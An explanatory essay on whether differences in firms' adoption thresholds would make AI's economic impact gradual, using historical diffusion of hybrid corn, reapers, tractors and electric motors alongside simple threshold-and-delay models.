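# Whether differences in adoption thresholds smooth the economic impact of AI

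## How a technology's spread follows from each user's threshold

The diffusion of a technology is the process by which firms and households adopt it, usually in place of something older. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have studied diffusion since the 1940s, for products from hybrid corn to mobile phones. Most of the records they have plotted follow an S-curve, in which the number of users grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The time this takes varies widely. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) reports that in the United States, the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of households to three quarters, while the video recorder took less than 10.

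One explanation for the S-curve is that users differ, so they switch at different times. Suppose AI systems improve at a steady rate and each firm switches to them at its own point, some call centres early and some hospitals late. These differences make the total effect on the economy gradual only if the switching points are spread widely compared with the speed at which AI improves, and whether they are has to be measured.

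Capability is what AI systems can do, adoption is how many firms or tasks use them, and the effect on output is how much that use changes what the economy produces. The three can grow at very different rates. Adoption, for example, can rise steeply while output barely changes, at least for a while. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from early 2026 by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, found that more than two thirds of the executives surveyed used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

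### Thresholds and the common driver

An adoption threshold is the level of capability or price at which a given firm or task switches to a technology. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2003) recalls arriving at the idea in the 1960s while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain in the American Midwest. The reaper saved harvest wages, but a farmer had to buy a whole one however little grain he grew, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. Farmers with a lot of wheat bought first, and those with less followed once wages had risen relative to the cost of the machine and its inventor, McCormick, had improved the design.

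In this account, every farmer knows about the machine and makes the lower-cost choice at every moment, so adoption stretches over years only because farms differ. David points out that identical firms would all choose the same adoption date, and only the time needed to install the equipment would spread the change out.

Wages, machine prices and the reaper's design affected every farm at once. They were common drivers, meaning factors that move every potential user towards its threshold at the same time. For AI, the obvious common drivers are the models' capability and the price of running them.

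*The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* put the size distribution of farms into David's model and reproduced the S-shaped spread of the reaper there between 1850 and 1870. Improvements in the reaper's design explained most of the spread, followed by the growing scale of farming and then by changes in wages and prices. But Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farms among the early buyers. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services had developed, so a farmer's own fields no longer had to be large enough to justify buying the machine. A user's threshold therefore depends partly on the arrangements around them, which can change. For example, a small firm that could never build its own AI system may get one through the accounting software it already rents.

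The model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) has the same structure as the reaper model, with tasks in place of farms. It splits all human work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below an "automation index" that rises over time. The model describes what machines can do, though, and firms may take longer to use them.

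### From thresholds to a curve

Line up all potential users by threshold, and let F(c) be the share whose threshold lies at or below the level c. Let C(t) be the level of capability at time t. The share of users who have adopted by then is

A(t) = F(C(t)).

Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, sets this out in general form and calls it an externally driven moving equilibrium model, because the push comes entirely from outside the group of users. The speed of adoption follows by the chain rule:

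dA/dt = f(C(t)) × C′(t),

where f is the density of thresholds, meaning how thickly users crowd around a given level. In words, the number of new users per year is the crowd waiting at the level AI has just reached, multiplied by how fast that level is rising. A big crowd and slow progress can give the same rate as a small crowd and fast progress.

Some numbers make this concrete. Measure capability on a natural-log scale, so that equal steps mean equal multiplications, and let it rise by g a year. Let the thresholds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution on that scale, and call its standard deviation s the spread. A tenth of users then have thresholds more than 1.28 spreads below the middle, and another tenth have thresholds more than 1.28 spreads above it. Capability has to travel 2.56s to get from the first mark to the second, at g a year, so

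10–90 time = 2.56 s / g.

The 10–90 time is the number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. (That level need not be everyone. Electric motors in American manufacturing, in Hall's figures, levelled off at around 90% of horsepower.)

If s = 2, the user at the 90% mark needs AI about 170 times as capable as the user at the 10% mark does. If g is 0.5, so that capability grows by about 65% a year, the 10–90 time is about 10 years, and adoption peaks at a rate of about 10% of all users a year. If g is 2, so that capability grows more than sevenfold a year, the 10–90 time falls to 2.6 years and the peak rate rises to 40% a year. The 10–90 time depends on the ratio of the spread in users' thresholds to the speed of capability growth, so large differences between users do not by themselves make adoption slow.

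Possible real-world drivers move at different speeds. Korinek and Suh cite two, with their speeds as of 2024. The performance of leading computer chips doubled about every two years (g of roughly 0.35), and the computation that went into cutting-edge AI systems doubled about every six months (g of roughly 1.4). The table gives the 10–90 time in years at these two speeds and at the two in the example.

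| Progress a year (g) | Spread s = 1 | Spread s = 2 | Spread s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (doubling every two years) | 7.4 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 10 | 21 |
| 1.4 (doubling every six months) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

The spread of users' thresholds and the technology's progress have to be measured on the same scale. If that scale is doublings of computation, two doublings may not bring a law firm twice as far towards its threshold as one does.

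The bell shape matters less. David used a slightly different distribution, the log-logistic, and a driver that changes at a constant percentage rate. Together they produce exactly the logistic curve that statisticians often fit to adoption data. The curve's slope is the driver's rate of change multiplied by a measure of how tightly the thresholds cluster. Expressed in terms of spread, his version gives a 10–90 time of 2.42 s/g. Even a flat distribution gives only 2.77 s/g.

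David cautions that the slope of such a curve does not indicate how profitable the technology is, a point that people who fit these curves often miss. A steep curve may mean only that users are alike. In the simplest version of the model, a firm that switches exactly at its threshold has no net gain at first, because costs and benefits are equal at that point. It gains later, as capability rises further past its threshold.

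### One hump or two

On a histogram of users' thresholds, adoption over time can be shown by a vertical line moving from left to right at a steady pace. The share of users who have adopted is the area to the left of the line. That area grows slowly as the line crosses the thin left tail, quickly as it crosses the hump, and slowly again over the right tail, which produces an S-curve. Hall describes the same process in terms of money, where an S-curve appears if the benefits to users are roughly normally distributed and the technology's cost falls steadily.

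If the histogram has two humps, adoption comes in two waves, with a plateau while the line crosses the nearly empty stretch between them. For example, suppose half of all uses cluster around one threshold and half around another, 6 units higher on the log scale, each cluster has a spread of 0.5, and g is 1. Each wave then has a 10–90 time of 1.3 years. Almost nothing happens for nearly four years between them, and an observer could easily mistake this pause for the final level of adoption. The 10–90 time for the whole population is just under 7 years, much longer than either wave takes.

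One of Korinek and Suh's scenarios is somewhat like this. It has a large bout of automation in the near term, for example because AI quickly takes over cognitive jobs, followed by a long tail of harder tasks. The farm tractor may be an older parallel. According to *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, it spread rapidly in the narrow uses it was first built for, but its range of uses stayed limited until the technology became more general.

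A technology's spread need not start slowly. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the complexity of tasks follows a Pareto distribution, which is densest at the lowest complexity and has a very long upper tail, while the automation index grows exponentially. Machines then become able to do a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the share of tasks they can do rises fastest at the start and more and more slowly after that.

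Inferring thresholds from an adoption curve is much harder than deriving the curve from thresholds. Young warns that the model has no predictive power without more knowledge of both F and the driver, because any rising curve can come from many different pairs of the two. An S-curve might reflect a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds and steady progress, or evenly spaced thresholds and progress that accelerated and then slowed. For AI, F is itself uncertain, and more so if thresholds are correlated, so that if one turns out to be low, the others tend to be low as well.

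### Continuous and slow are different things

With a bell-shaped distribution and steady progress, adoption is mathematically continuous, however short the 10–90 time is. What matters to people living through the change is whether it is abrupt, meaning that the 10–90 time is short compared with the time firms, workers and governments need to adjust. A rise over 2.6 years might be manageable for a software company but abrupt for a country that needs a decade to retrain its clerks.

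AI capability can likewise improve continuously and still improve fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep to ski safely. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, from 2023, also expects no break in the trend, but predicts less than a year between AI that matches human experts at AI research and AI that could easily overthrow humanity. Both forecasts are about what AI can do, and how quickly firms would adopt it depends on their thresholds.

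A thought experiment from the other side of that debate, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, hardly anyone notices. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Progress is steady, with g at about 1.1, so the sudden change comes from an unstated assumption that the uses that matter have thresholds packed between 66 and 200. For the middle 80% of a bell-shaped distribution to fit into that single year, the spread, s, would have to be about 0.43. At the same rate of progress, an s nearer 4 would stretch the change over more than nine years. On this reading, the two sides could disagree about the economy even if they agreed about every benchmark.

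### Where the relation breaks down

The formula F(C(t)) assumes that users switch as soon as capability reaches their thresholds, that they pay no attention to each other, and that capability itself moves smoothly. Each assumption can fail:

- **Delay.** Users who procrastinate, or who wait for old equipment to wear out, trail behind F(C(t)), and Young proves that if delay is the only thing at work, the curve is steepest at the start and never S-shaped.
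- **Copying.** When people imitate each other strongly enough, a smooth driver can produce a sudden jump, and Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, show that the critical strength of imitation is proportional to the spread, so a varied population is harder to tip.
- **Dependence on others.** Where a technology is worth more the more people use it, as with the fax machine, each adoption lowers the thresholds of those who have not yet switched, and F no longer stays put.
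- **A jump in the common driver.** If a single new model raises capability in one large step, every user whose threshold lies within that step has reason to switch at once, and only the users beyond it are left to smooth anything.

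## The case that differences between users make adoption gradual

Most of the evidence that differences between users slow a technology's spread comes from North American farming, where farms were numerous and varied, farmers made their own decisions, and government statisticians kept records for decades. Economists have studied hybrid corn, the mechanical reaper and the tractor most closely. Each took a long time to reach most of its users. Much of the delay can be explained by how much switching would have cost or earned particular farms at particular times, with little need to assume that farmers were stubborn.

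### Hybrid corn, state by state

Hybrid corn is grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. It yields more than ordinary corn, but farmers have to buy new seed every year because saved seed loses much of the yield gain. It spread through the American Midwest in the 1930s and through the South a decade later.

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each year and fitted a logistic curve to it, separately for 31 states and for 132 of the smaller districts that the Department of Agriculture uses for its crop statistics:

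P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)).

P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the slope and a sets the curve's position in time. He called the date at which an area reached 10% of its ceiling its "origin". Three numbers (origin, slope and ceiling) then summarize each area's adoption history. The time taken to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is 4.4 divided by the slope.

| State | Origin | Slope | Ceiling | 10–90 time (years) |
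|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 0.62 | 97% | 7.1 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

The fits are very close, with an r² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) between 0.89 and 0.99 in every state. Griliches advised some caution because he had chosen the ceilings by eye and dropped the years at either end of each curve. The Department had also told its state statisticians to use a growth curve when they were in doubt about a figure. Some of the smoothness may therefore come from the statisticians, though Griliches read their correspondence and thought the effect was small.

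When districts began planting hybrid corn depended mostly on the supply of seed. A hybrid that did well in Iowa often failed in the South, where the growing season, insects and diseases were different, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Seed companies started where they expected to sell most. When Griliches grouped districts by the year they began, the correlation between that year and the density of corn growing was −0.82, and −0.94 if he left out the Southeast, where public research had come late and some states kept outside companies away. Selling was also cheaper in the Midwest, where salesmen visited farmers one by one. That would have cost far too much in the South, where corn plots were small and scattered. Southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids before the mid-1940s, so Griliches thought it was wrong to call them slow for not planting hybrids earlier.

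Griliches attributed the differences in slope to profit. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so farms with better land gained more bushels per acre, and farms with more acres of corn gained more in total. Average yield and average corn acreage per farm explained about two thirds of the variation in slope between states, and much of the variation in ceilings. Every farmer profited where the average gain was large, but where it was small, some would have lost money by switching and never did. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) put the ceiling in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas at only 30 to 60% of corn acreage.

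The ceilings fit the threshold account well, since farms that stood to lose from switching stayed out. The slopes fit it less well. Griliches thought farmers took time to convince themselves that the new seed was better, and that they noticed a big difference more easily than a small one. Almost nobody planted a whole farm with hybrids on the first try. His explanation allows for differences in what farmers knew, but it uses an average farm's profit from switching.

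David objects to reasoning from that average farm. The hybrid plant took more out of the soil, so the farmer might need fertiliser, tanks to hold it and perhaps a new well. He might also need enough cash to buy seed again after a failed harvest. A farmer with poor access to credit could know all about hybrid corn and still be right to refuse it. If so, he would switch only after his circumstances changed, however much he learned about the seed.

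### Steep local curves and a slow national one

Iowa went from 10% to 90% hybrid corn in about four years, and the median state took just under nine. Averaging Griliches's 31 state curves, with each state counting equally, gives a national time of about 14 years, from 1938 to 1952, which is about 60% longer than the median state took.

The difference arises because states started adopting at different times. Iowa passed the halfway point late in 1937, and Georgia passed half of its own, lower ceiling in 1952, when Iowa's farmers had already been planting almost nothing but hybrids for a decade. By the same calculation, a little over half of the variance in adoption dates was between states and the rest was within them.

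The same thing happened on a smaller scale within states. Illinois as a whole has a slope of 0.79, or a 10–90 time of 5.6 years, but seven of the nine Illinois districts in the study have steeper curves, and the median district took about four years. Griliches noticed the pattern but had no way to build it into his analysis. David argued that if mixing unlike states flattens the national curve, then mixing unlike counties should flatten a state's curve, and mixing unlike farms should flatten a county's. Gradual adoption may consist entirely of many farmers each switching fairly quickly at different times.

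This is the strongest case for the smoothing view. It also supports David's warning against inferring profit from the slope of an adoption curve, since the national curve is flatter than Iowa's partly because it combines places that started at different times.

Farmers adopted at different times partly because breeders needed years to produce seed for each region, not only because the farmers' thresholds differed. A new AI model can reach Iowa and Georgia on the same day, so this kind of delay applies to AI only where someone has to adapt the model to a particular trade or firm.

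### The reaper and the size of farms

The mechanical reaper is a clearer example. According to the Richmond Fed, Obed Hussey patented his reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, but farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation for the rise in sales was the Crimean War, which cut off Russian grain and raised the price of wheat. David pointed instead to the size of farms and the rising cost of labour.

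Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out David's calculation. It has two steps:

annual cost of a reaper = (depreciation rate + half the interest rate) × price

threshold acreage = annual cost ÷ (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage).

The calculation uses half the interest rate because, on average over the machine's life, the farmer has about half of its price tied up in it.

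Canadian-made reapers cost $125 to $130. For illustration, if a $130 reaper lasts ten years and interest is 6%, it costs (0.10 + 0.03) × $130 = $16.90 a year. If it also saves a third of a day's work on each acre, then at a harvest wage of $1.20 a day it saves 40 cents an acre, so buying one pays only on farms with more than about 42 acres of grain.

The last column of the table shows how the share of farms above the threshold changes as the wage rises, assuming the median farm has 25 acres of grain and the logarithms of farm size follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.6.

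| Daily wage | Saving per acre | Threshold (acres) | Share of farms above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | $0.30 | 56 | 9% |
| $1.20 | $0.40 | 42 | 19% |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 34 | 31% |
| $1.80 | $0.60 | 28 | 42% |
| $2.40 | $0.80 | 21 | 61% |

Each farmer in this example switches suddenly and completely at a particular wage, but total adoption still rises smoothly. It also rises slowly, with a 10–90 time of about 51 years if wages grow 3% a year and everything else stays fixed. Better machines speed this up. The self-raking reaper, for example, needed one operator instead of two, so it saved more labour per acre. If rising wages and better designs together lowered the threshold by 10% a year, the 10–90 time would be about 15 years.

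David compared the threshold with the size of the average farm. Pomfret used the whole distribution of farm sizes, which is why his ranking of the causes in Ontario puts wages and machine prices last, the reverse of David's ranking for the American Midwest. Pomfret also found a critical region in which changes that had previously had little effect suddenly had a large one. In the invented example above, when the threshold falls by a fifth from 100 acres to 80, fewer than 2% of farms cross it, but when it falls by a fifth from 30 acres to 24, nearly 15% do. Someone who predicted the second effect from the first would have badly underestimated it, even though neither the farms nor the technology had changed abruptly.

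### Farmers who shared machines

The calculation assumes that a farmer buys one reaper and uses it only on his own land. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, found in the McCormick company's sales ledgers that many farmers did not. In a random sample, joint buyers accounted for 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% in 1859. Other farmers bought a machine and cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. An 1849 McCormick advertisement claimed that many buyers had earned back the price this way in a single year, though the company had an incentive to exaggerate.

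If two neighbours split the cost equally, each needs half the acreage, which has the same effect as doubling the wage. At a wage of $1.20 a day, sharing lowers the threshold from 42 acres to 21 and raises the share of farms above it from 19% to 61%.

A farmer who can pay someone with a reaping machine to cut his grain by the acre compares the fee with the labour it saves per acre, so his decision is the same whether he has 10 acres or 100. If neighbouring farms also pay the same wage, they should all want to switch at about the same time, and differences in farm size no longer make adoption gradual. Firms mostly rent AI by the month or by the amount they use, so in this respect it is more like a hired reaper than a purchased one. But firms still differ in how much work they must do before a rented system is useful to them.

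Olmstead also doubted the numbers used to calculate the threshold. An Illinois agricultural committee of the 1850s assumed that a reaper lasted five years, and one manufacturer's credit terms in 1860 implied an interest rate of 29%. With those figures, the annual cost in the example rises from $16.90 to about $45 and the threshold rises to 112 acres, which fewer than 1% of the invented farms could reach. If real farmers faced similar terms, the model without sharing predicts almost no sales, and sharing must explain much of the adoption that occurred.

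Pomfret defended the simpler model for Ontario. He found no evidence that farmers there shared machines, and argued that the layout of the farms made it awkward to move a heavy machine between them, but he admitted that this was far from proven. Evidence from the United States weighs against the simpler model. Olmstead and Rhode, who found many small farms among the early buyers, concluded that northern farms were less self-contained than economists had assumed.

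Pomfret himself raised a further difficulty. A farmer who can get a reaper may plant more wheat, because he no longer worries about finding enough workers at harvest. Farms then grow towards the threshold as the threshold falls. This would not undermine the account of how many farmers bought reapers, but it would make it hard to tell how much of the spread came from bigger farms and how much from the reaper itself.

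### Tractors, wages and the option to wait

Tractors replaced horses and mules on American farms between about 1910 and 1960, and economists long found the slow pace puzzling. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) summarises a 2014 explanation by Manuelli and Seshadri that doesn't rely on ignorance or inertia among farmers. Tractors kept getting better, so the price for a given quality kept falling. Most of that fall came early, but it did not bring widespread adoption because farm labour was still cheap. Wages were roughly flat until 1930 and then slipped a little. When they rose steeply in the 1940s, a machine that saved labour became worth much more.

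Manuelli and Seshadri's result is good evidence that slow adoption can be sensible, but weaker evidence that differences among farms caused it. Of the two drivers common to all farms, one changed mostly in the early years and the other hardly changed for twenty years, so even fairly similar farms would have taken a long time to reach their thresholds. This leaves open how quickly they would have switched once they reached them.

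A technology that keeps improving also gives people a reason to wait. David describes a model he built with Trond Olsen in which a firm can buy a machine now or buy it later for less. The firm should buy on the date when

yearly benefit = interest on the price + the yearly fall in the price.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000, interest is 5%, and the price is falling by 20% a year. A firm that ignored the falling price would buy once the machine brought in $5,000 a year. A firm that looks ahead would wait until it brought in $25,000 a year. If the yearly benefit is fixed, the second firm buys about eight years later than the first, when the price has fallen far enough.

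In the simplest version, waiting for the price to fall delays adoption without making it more gradual. Every firm waits the same eight years, so the whole curve moves to the right and the time from 10% to 90% adoption stays the same. Waiting stretches the curve only if some firms look further ahead than others, or if firms expect the price to fall at different rates.

Outside farming, the record is mixed. Stokey cites Edwin Mansfield's study of 12 major innovations, nearly all requiring heavy equipment, in coal, steel, brewing and the railways. It took an average of 7.8 years for half of the firms to adopt an innovation, and as long as 15. But it took as little as 0.9 years, even though firms differed in all four industries.

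### Henry Wallace and the droughts

Hybrid corn is the strongest case for the smoothing view, but Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes Griliches's account of its early years. Griliches had assumed that hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn from the beginning. Sutch used field trials in which Iowa farmers grew the two side by side. Between 1926 and 1933 the average advantage was 9.3%, and only 7% in the district where hybrids first caught on.

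An advantage of that size did not cover the cost of the seed. Hybrid seed sold for $6 a bushel during the Depression and a bushel planted two acres, so it cost $3 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932. A farmer therefore needed about nine extra bushels an acre to break even, and Sutch estimates that a typical farmer could expect fewer than four and a very good farmer about six. By these figures, hardly any farm in Iowa had reached its adoption threshold, yet some farmers were already buying hybrid seed.

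Sutch gives much of the credit to Henry Wallace, who founded the leading hybrid seed company in 1926 and became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. The company's salesmen would pick a farmer, usually one on each lane, give him free seed for half his land, and take half of the extra crop in return. This removed the cost and the risk, lowering that farmer's threshold to almost nothing. Wallace's department promoted hybrids too. Its widely distributed 1936 yearbook dealt entirely with plant and animal breeding, and carried a headline about yield gains of up to 35%.

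In 1934 and again in 1936, drought ruined so much of Iowa's corn that farmers left 30 to 40% of what they had planted unharvested. Hybrid corn's advantage over other corn was larger in bad years than in good ones, and one seed dealer recalled that in many areas hybrids had yielded about twice as much as the other corn on the same farm. Farmers across the region saw this in the same summer. The following year, the hybrid share of corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois.

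These jumps are large, but they should be compared with the rises that Griliches's smooth curves imply. His curve for Iowa implies a rise of about 17 points in 1937 and a larger one in each of the next two years, so the drought's effect is hardly visible there. For Illinois, the curve implies a rise of about 12 points, and the actual rise was nearly double that. The comparison may understate the drought's effect, because Griliches fitted his curves to data that include it, and a shock that sped up everyone's adoption would have made the whole curve steeper.

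Sutch even suggests that hybrid corn might have failed altogether without Wallace and the droughts. This is harder to establish, because the seed was improving, and its average advantage in the trials of 1937 to 1939 was already 16%, enough to make switching worthwhile for many farms. But he points out that seed companies paid for the research that improved the seed out of their sales. If he is right, early adoption helped produce the later improvements that carried other farmers past their thresholds one after another.

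Even so, the shock did not make the national change abrupt. Drought could lead a farmer in Illinois to switch sooner, because suitable seed was available for the next spring, but a farmer in Georgia would have to wait another decade for a hybrid that grew well there. A common shock speeds adoption among users who can already get a version of the technology that suits them, and in 1936 a large part of the country had no suitable hybrid.

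The effect on output took even longer. American corn yields averaged about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 and 135 bushels in 2000 to 2002, although hybrids covered 96% of the acreage by 1960. Sutch points out that yields of wheat, cotton, oats and barley turned upward at about the same time as corn yields, without commercial hybrids, and he thinks cheap synthetic fertiliser is the only cause they could all have shared. The causes are hard to separate for corn because breeders developed hybrids that could use heavy fertiliser and grow close together, and farmers could not plant the rows that close until they had replaced their horses, which needed room to walk between them.

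## The case that organisations change too slowly for a sudden effect

If every firm in a country had the same adoption threshold and a new AI model carried all of them past it on one day, they would all switch together, like the identical farms in David's model, except for the time installation took. People who expect AI's effect to be gradual often think this installation time matters most. A firm that stands to gain still has to find a product that does the job, test it, retrain its staff, rearrange the work and perhaps wait for a change in the law. If that takes years, and some firms finish sooner than others, the effect is gradual even when thresholds hardly differ.

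### Four stages with separate speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They divide the process into four stages and use "diffusion" only for the last, a narrower meaning than usual. The limits in the table come from the slides for Narayanan's World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

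| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products on those methods, such as code editors | AI that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
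| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Reorganising firms and changing laws takes years |

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, gives some of their examples. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The later stages also delay the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a chess program, surpassed every human after only a few hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars took two decades because their developers could learn only from driving on real roads.

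This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. In the most recent restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

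The economist Tyler Cowen is another optimist about AI who expects its effect to be slow. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) points out that new technologies have usually taken longer to spread than even sophisticated observers expected. Electricity arguably took up to forty years. He thinks AI will be faster than that, and guesses that it will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, this would make the economy about 16% larger after thirty years.

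Much of Cowen's argument concerns government and the sectors it subsidises, which already make up a large share of GDP and which he doesn't expect to adopt AI quickly or use it well. Their share tends to grow as other sectors become more efficient. American growth has also rarely been far from 2% a year, even as new technologies arrived, though Cowen admits that he can't explain why. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, goes further, arguing that society resists change more now than in earlier eras and that the AI revolution could take a century.

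### Electric motors and the redesigned factory

The usual historical model for this view is the electrification of factories. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in History News Network's retelling, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change from shafts and belts to electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Motors saved energy, but the larger gain was more output from the same labour and capital.

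To get that larger gain, owners had to redesign the factory. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this often required a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a steam plant that still ran well. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of a 1990 paper by David, electric motors supplied about 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and about 50% around 1920. If growth was logistic with the ceiling of about 90% that Hall reports, those two figures imply a 10–90 time of roughly 30 years.

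Electricity's effect on output came very late but was not especially gradual once it began. It came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, when power was cheap, the old plants had worn out and a building boom was under way. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929 than in the decade before. Roughly half of the acceleration was associated with the motor capacity that each industry had installed. Over ten years, an extra 5 points a year makes productivity about 60% higher than it would have been.

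David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, used the same history to explain why computers had done so little for American productivity. A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. A new one needs new plant, skills, kinds of organisation, regulations and habits. David thought that these typically took decades to put in place, and that productivity might suffer while firms tried approaches that failed.

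The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the last point into the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology first spends heavily on things that national accounts mostly leave out, such as training and new ways of working. Measured productivity falls while the firm makes these investments and rises when they pay off. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* links the J-curve to David's work, since a technology may seem to hurt productivity growth while businesses are still learning to use it.

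For example, take a firm with 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise the work around AI, and recorded output drops from $10 million to $9 million. A year later the ten return to their old jobs, everyone is 15% more productive, and output rises to $11.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, although the real improvement is 15%. The J-curve explains why a large effect might stay hidden for years, but it doesn't explain why the effect would then appear gradually unless firms go through the dip at different times.

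### The delay as an equation

Let k be the rate at which firms that would gain from switching actually do so. Adoption then follows

dA/dt = k × (F(C(t)) − A(t)),

where F(C(t)) is the share of firms past their thresholds and A(t) is the share that have adopted. The difference between them is a backlog of firms that would gain from AI but haven't switched yet. At k = 0.2, about 18% of the firms in the backlog switch in the course of a year, and the average wait is five years.

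If AI carried every firm past its threshold overnight, adoption would be

A(t) = 1 − e^(−kt).

This reaches 10% after 0.1/k years and 90% after 2.3/k years, so the 10–90 time is 2.2/k, or 11 years at k = 0.2 and 2.2 years at k = 1. The table also includes cases in which AI takes longer to pass the middle 80% of thresholds, assuming the thresholds follow a bell curve and AI progresses steadily.

| Time for AI to pass the middle 80% of thresholds | 10–90 time at k = 0.2 | At k = 0.5 | At k = 1 |
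|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 11 years | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 5.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 years | 15 years | 11.1 years | 10.3 years |

The 10–90 time depends mostly on the slower process. At k = 0.2, it is at least 11 years however fast AI progresses, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in the terms of this model. At k = 1, delay adds little to the 10–90 time if thresholds are widely spread, and it does little to prevent a sudden effect if they are close together.

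The model can include Cowen's slow sectors if k varies between firms. Suppose half of firms have k = 1, half have k = 0.1, and all pass their thresholds overnight. The 10–90 time is then about 16 years, but more than half of all firms have adopted after two years. Slow universities and government offices would therefore delay the end of the process but do little to slow its start.

Electrification doesn't fit a fixed k. If all factories had stood to gain from electric motors in 1881, a k that matched the 5% of factory power that was electric in 1899 would predict only 11% in 1920, but the actual share was about half. Either many factories passed their thresholds only as power became cheaper, or the delay shortened as engineers learned to design electric factories. The history is good evidence that large reorganisations are slow, but weaker evidence that delay alone was the cause.

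It is also hard to tell delay from thresholds today. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared management practices and AI use in British firms. It found that adopting AI is more closely associated with organisational capital, such as good management and work routines, than adopting other technologies is. Firms that were good at setting targets were more likely to use AI. This correlation could arise because badly run firms are slow to take up AI that would already pay, which is a low k, or because AI would not pay in those firms until they were better run, which is a high threshold.

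### When the delay shortens

The analysis so far holds k constant, but k may change. Davidson notes in his *Takeoff speeds report* that if delays to broad adoption are shorter for more advanced AI, the effects will rise faster than the capabilities do. The effects can also rise more slowly than capabilities if obstacles take many decades to overcome.

The delays could be shorter for AI. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt to the way a firm already works, whereas firms had to change their work to suit earlier technologies. A system could do much of its own installation if it can read a company's manuals, write the software to connect itself to the company's records and train the staff. Start-ups that adopt AI quickly might also take business from slower firms, which would raise AI's share of output even if no established firm sped up.

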